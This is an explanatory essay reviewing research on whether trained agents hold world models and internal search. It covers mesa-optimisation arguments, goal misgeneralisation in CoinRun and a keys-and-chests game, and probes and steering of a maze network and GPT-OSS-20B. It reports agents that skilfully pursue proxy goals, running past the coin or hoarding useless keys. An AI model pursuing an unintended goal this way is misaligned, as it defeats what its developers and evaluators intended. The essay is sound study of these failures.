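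The agent looks up the table for its present goal, compares the values of the neighbouring squares and steps onto the best one. The map can be recovered from its policy, but the agent never works out where a sequence of moves would lead. The tables are also a poor substitute for a map if a gap closes, because that one change affects a great many values.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) similarly extracts a model from a neural network's values. Someone who knows the values and the rewards can try to solve the Bellman equation for the effects of actions. The agent controlled Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, and had trained on only four goals, each a position for the fingertip. A second policy, trained entirely inside the extracted model, was close to optimal on all three test tasks. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward also had more accurate models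 (the rank correlation between reward and model error was −0.98). But a larger network could improve both the behaviour and the accuracy of the values without the agent ever using the values as a model.

Richens and colleagues accept this distinction. They state that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. In their discussion, they make the bolder claim that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is right if "model-free" describes a policy that carries no information about the effects of actions. But the term usually describes the training, and model-free training could produce the 26 tables. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) titled the conference version *General agents need world models*, but "contain" would describe their result more accurately than "need".

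*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) avoids the problem by addressing only how much information about its environment a successful policy must hold, without making any claim about the form of an internal model. This restriction is sensible because information can be present in a very weak sense. Richens and colleagues make the same criticism of the older "good regulator" theorem, which some people cite as proof that anything that controls a system must model it. Under that theorem, a policy that always takes the same action could count as a model.

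An overseer could still use the extracted model to predict the results of an agent's actions. But the model describes the environment in which the agent succeeded. The theorem assumes that the environment's rules never change, so it doesn't show that the agent will cope if they do. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in the same one, in particular knowledge of what causes what.

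### Whether training favours internal search

A policy with a world model can plan in the classical sense only if it also has a procedure for searching that model. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) argued that training may well produce such a procedure, and called a trained system that itself runs an optimisation process a *mesa-optimiser*.

The argument from compactness is that if training is biased toward simpler policies, it should tend to produce policies that search. A policy that stores a good response to every situation in a complex task has to be enormous, whereas a search procedure with an objective can be much smaller because it works out responses as needed. In route planning, for example, Dijkstra's algorithm and a map take up far less space than a table listing the first move for every start and destination.

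Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, replied that this is the wrong kind of simplicity. Vendrov uses "search" to mean evaluating several candidates and returning the best. Search programs are often short, and human programmers like short programs because their time costs more than the computer's. But a short program can take a very long time to run, and a neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each decision. Vendrov's example is a network with about 50 steps in series and 100 million multiplications and additions in each. Computation spent testing bad candidates can't be used for a better rule of thumb. Large networks also have more weights than they need, so saving space matters little.

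The compactness argument depends on what kinds of functions training tends to find. In the discussion under the essay, one defender of the argument reasoned that more settings of a network's weights produce a given simple behaviour than a given complex one, so training is more likely to find the simple one. Vendrov answered that training tends to find numerically small functions, which need not have short descriptions. Neither side showed how closely numerical smallness and short description length are related in a large network.

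John Wentworth added two arguments that depend less on this question. One is that search can require much less computation than testing every candidate, because there are general ways to generate heuristics. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives an easier problem whose solution is a straight line to the goal, and the length of that line is a useful guide when searching the real maze. Dropping a constraint in this way works on a very wide range of problems.

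His other argument is that search is recursive. A route across a country breaks down into routes between cities, and one procedure can find them all if it accepts any start and any destination. A network that learned such a procedure could reuse it. It would also be *retargetable*, meaning that one could change its goal without changing the rest.

Vendrov added this response to the essay's caveats. Another caveat was that training might produce search in tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes.

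The Sokoban networks are now the clearest case of something like learned search, and they fit that caveat well because the levels vary a great deal. They use a small set of kernels to extend routes everywhere on the board, but this doesn't support the compactness argument, because the designers, not training, made them apply the same kernels at every square. They give some support to the recursion argument, since they build routes from fragments and can connect different boxes to different targets, but nobody has shown that the procedure can solve other kinds of problem.

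The chess results count partly against both sides. In the discussion, Vendrov was less sure about AlphaZero's policy network but expected that it wasn't searching either. Leela's policy network, which is similar, represents the move it will make after its next one and uses it, so it is more than a collection of immediate reactions. But nobody has traced a comparison between lines of play, and a preference for safe moves can outweigh what the look-ahead finds, so what has been found is far from a compact search with a simple objective.

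The language models that Hanna and Ameisen studied seemed to learn planning one task at a time, starting with common tasks. This is evidence against a general-purpose search procedure in those models, but larger models may differ.

These findings suggest that Vendrov was right to doubt that training selects for search in general, but that some tasks lead networks to compute future steps. The task's regularities seem to matter more than the supposed preference for short programs. A commenter on the essay probably came closest by predicting many heuristics combined with a more efficient search that uses them.

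### Success at the wrong goal

A policy's success in training may not reveal what it has learned to pursue, whether or not it searches. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

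This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something that merely coincided with the intended goal in training. Success in the original levels could not have revealed the problem, because running right always led to the coin there.

Other experiments separated different pairs of goals. When an agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 cases. In a game with keys and chests, an agent earned a reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys that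 showed how many it was carrying.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to get coins placed anywhere. An evaluator's best protection is therefore to vary whatever happens to accompany success.

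The CoinRun agent's network did not have a single consistent goal, although its behaviour could suggest that it "wanted" to reach the end of the level. It had two outputs, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated the value of each state during training. The critic gave high values to states at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got that far, leaving the states the critic had rated highest. The actor had apparently learned to move right, which requires no representation of a destination. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

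They also give a formal test for whether behaviour is goal-directed. It compares how probable a run is if the system is pursuing some reward with how probable it is if the system is just following some fixed rule. In a small grid, the test classified a policy that walked to the goal's old position as an agent, but not a policy that had memorised one route and behaved randomly elsewhere. The test separates competence from incompetence, but a complete table of stored moves would pass it as easily as a planner would.

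### Cheese in a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of the networks from that earlier work. The network was trained in random mazes with cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

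The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of about 5,000 mazes in which the two paths diverged. Three distances predicted the outcome in 82.4 per cent of cases, so the choice was not simply random. One was the straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese, which mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. A planner with access to the whole maze would have no use for this distance, because cheese can be close but on the other side of a wall. The network's behaviour looks more like attraction to nearby cheese than a comparison of routes.

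About halfway through the network, there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 map. In 11 of them, high values marked the position of the cheese. To test what these channels did, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The network's preferred move at the junction changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese position they encode.

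They could also redirect the network by setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value, and it then often went towards the matching part of the maze. The method did not work for every location, and targets far from the path to the top-right corner were harder to reach. The researchers measured success by the average probability (a geometric mean) of each correct step on the way to the target. In 13-by-13 mazes this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per step, the chance of taking ten correct steps in a row is under 3 per cent. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

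This partly supports Wentworth's prediction of retargetability. But an edit that redirects the network may have changed where it registers cheese rather than its goal. Another experiment supports this possibility. The researchers calculated the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese, and subtracted it from the activations. The network then pursued the cheese much less, often as if it could not see any. Adding the difference did not make the network pursue the cheese more, though one might expect it to if the difference measured the strength of a desire.

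Mini and colleagues studied how the network represents its goals, but not how it finds its way through the maze. This gap matters to the dispute about search because random mazes are the case where Vendrov thought search might appear. The network could be tracing routes internally, as the Sokoban networks do, or using some other method that works on most mazes.

### A language model in a grid

An agent that goes the wrong way may have the wrong goal or the wrong idea of its surroundings. Richens and colleagues describe how a world model and a goal together determine what a planner should do. If we know the behaviour and either the goal or the model, we can try to infer the other, but behaviour alone often isn't enough to determine either.

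Arghal and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with GPT-OSS-20B by decoding the model's map of the grid from its activations and comparing its moves with that map. They first checked its moves against the optimal routes, and found that 97.3 per cent were optimal on seven-by-seven grids and 78.7 per cent on fifteen-by-fifteen ones. With no walls, every move was optimal, but in grids with as many walls as a maze, only 66.6 per cent were. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was not relying on a bias such as moving right.

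The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. With no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Seventy-five per cent of the suboptimal moves went towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training data that keys usually lead to progress in games. This behaviour is a milder version of the keys-and-chests problem, because the key distracted the model but the model nearly always reached the goal.

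A probe trained to decode the map from activations recorded before the model began to reason correctly identified the contents of about 70 per cent of squares. Its accuracy was highest on eleven-by-eleven grids, at 75.7 per cent, compared with 39.1 per cent for a simpler, linear probe. The decoded maps usually marked the true positions of the agent and the goal, but they also marked several neighbouring squares and represented the walls poorly.

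On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on its decoded map, including 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the 57.9 per cent needs to be compared with the figure for a map with random errors. Many mistakes would look optimal on that map too, because two of the four moves in an open grid are optimal whenever the goal lies diagonally. More of the model's moves were optimal in the real grid (86.9 per cent on average) than on the decoded map, so the model must have used information about the grid that the probe missed.

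The evidence for plans is weaker. A decoder tried to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. Using activations from before the reasoning, it got the first move right in 41.5 per cent of cases and the first five in 7.3 per cent. Random guessing would get five right only 0.1 per cent of the time, but that is too easy a standard. Someone who knew only that the goal was up and to the right, and guessed between those two moves, would get five right about 3 per cent of the time on an open grid. The decoder may therefore have read little more than the general direction of the goal. After the reasoning, it predicted the first move much better (66.5 per cent) but did worse on sequences of five or more. (A low score doesn't rule out a plan, since the model chose one move at a time and could change its mind.)

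Finally, the researchers replaced activations with those from grids where the agent or goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where they had decoded the maps and plans, did not change the moves. Replacing them in every layer at once did, but only at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the answer. Replacing everything the model computed about the grid is hardly different from showing it another grid. So the decoded map matches the behaviour, but nobody has shown that the model uses it in the form the probe decodes.

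### What it takes to act for the sake of a goal

A system may represent where a goal is without that representation influencing its actions. The representation may also influence its actions without the system selecting them because they lead to the goal. Vendrov's example of the second case is a thermostat, which represents the desired temperature and compares it with the present one to determine what to do. If somebody connects the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake, it will switch the air conditioner on when the room is too cold and keep it running as the room gets colder, because it doesn't select actions based on where they lead.

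| System | Represents where the goal is | The representation steers its behaviour | Selects actions for the sake of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent, with the coin as goal | Not shown: the coin barely affects the critic | No sign of it | No |
| Maze network, with the cheese as goal | Yes, in at least 11 channels | Yes, in part | Not shown |
| GPT-OSS-20B, with the goal square | Yes, roughly | Not shown for the decoded map | Some evidence from behaviour |

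The evidence in the last row is how often the language model fetched the key. It always did so when a door made the key necessary, but in only 17 per cent of runs without a door. A simple habit of collecting keys would not produce such a large difference, but a habit of collecting them when there is a door might, and the model's training text surely describes many games in which keys open doors.

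A better test would break that association. The experimenter could tell the model that an unfamiliar object opens the door and the key does nothing, then swap their roles in the next grid. A model that chooses its moves to reach the goal should fetch whichever object opens the door and leave the other alone. The maze network needs a similar test, with the cheese just behind a wall so that the path to it first leads away from it. If the network starts along that path, and changes direction when a new wall makes another path shorter, it is responding to where its moves lead and not just to where the cheese is.
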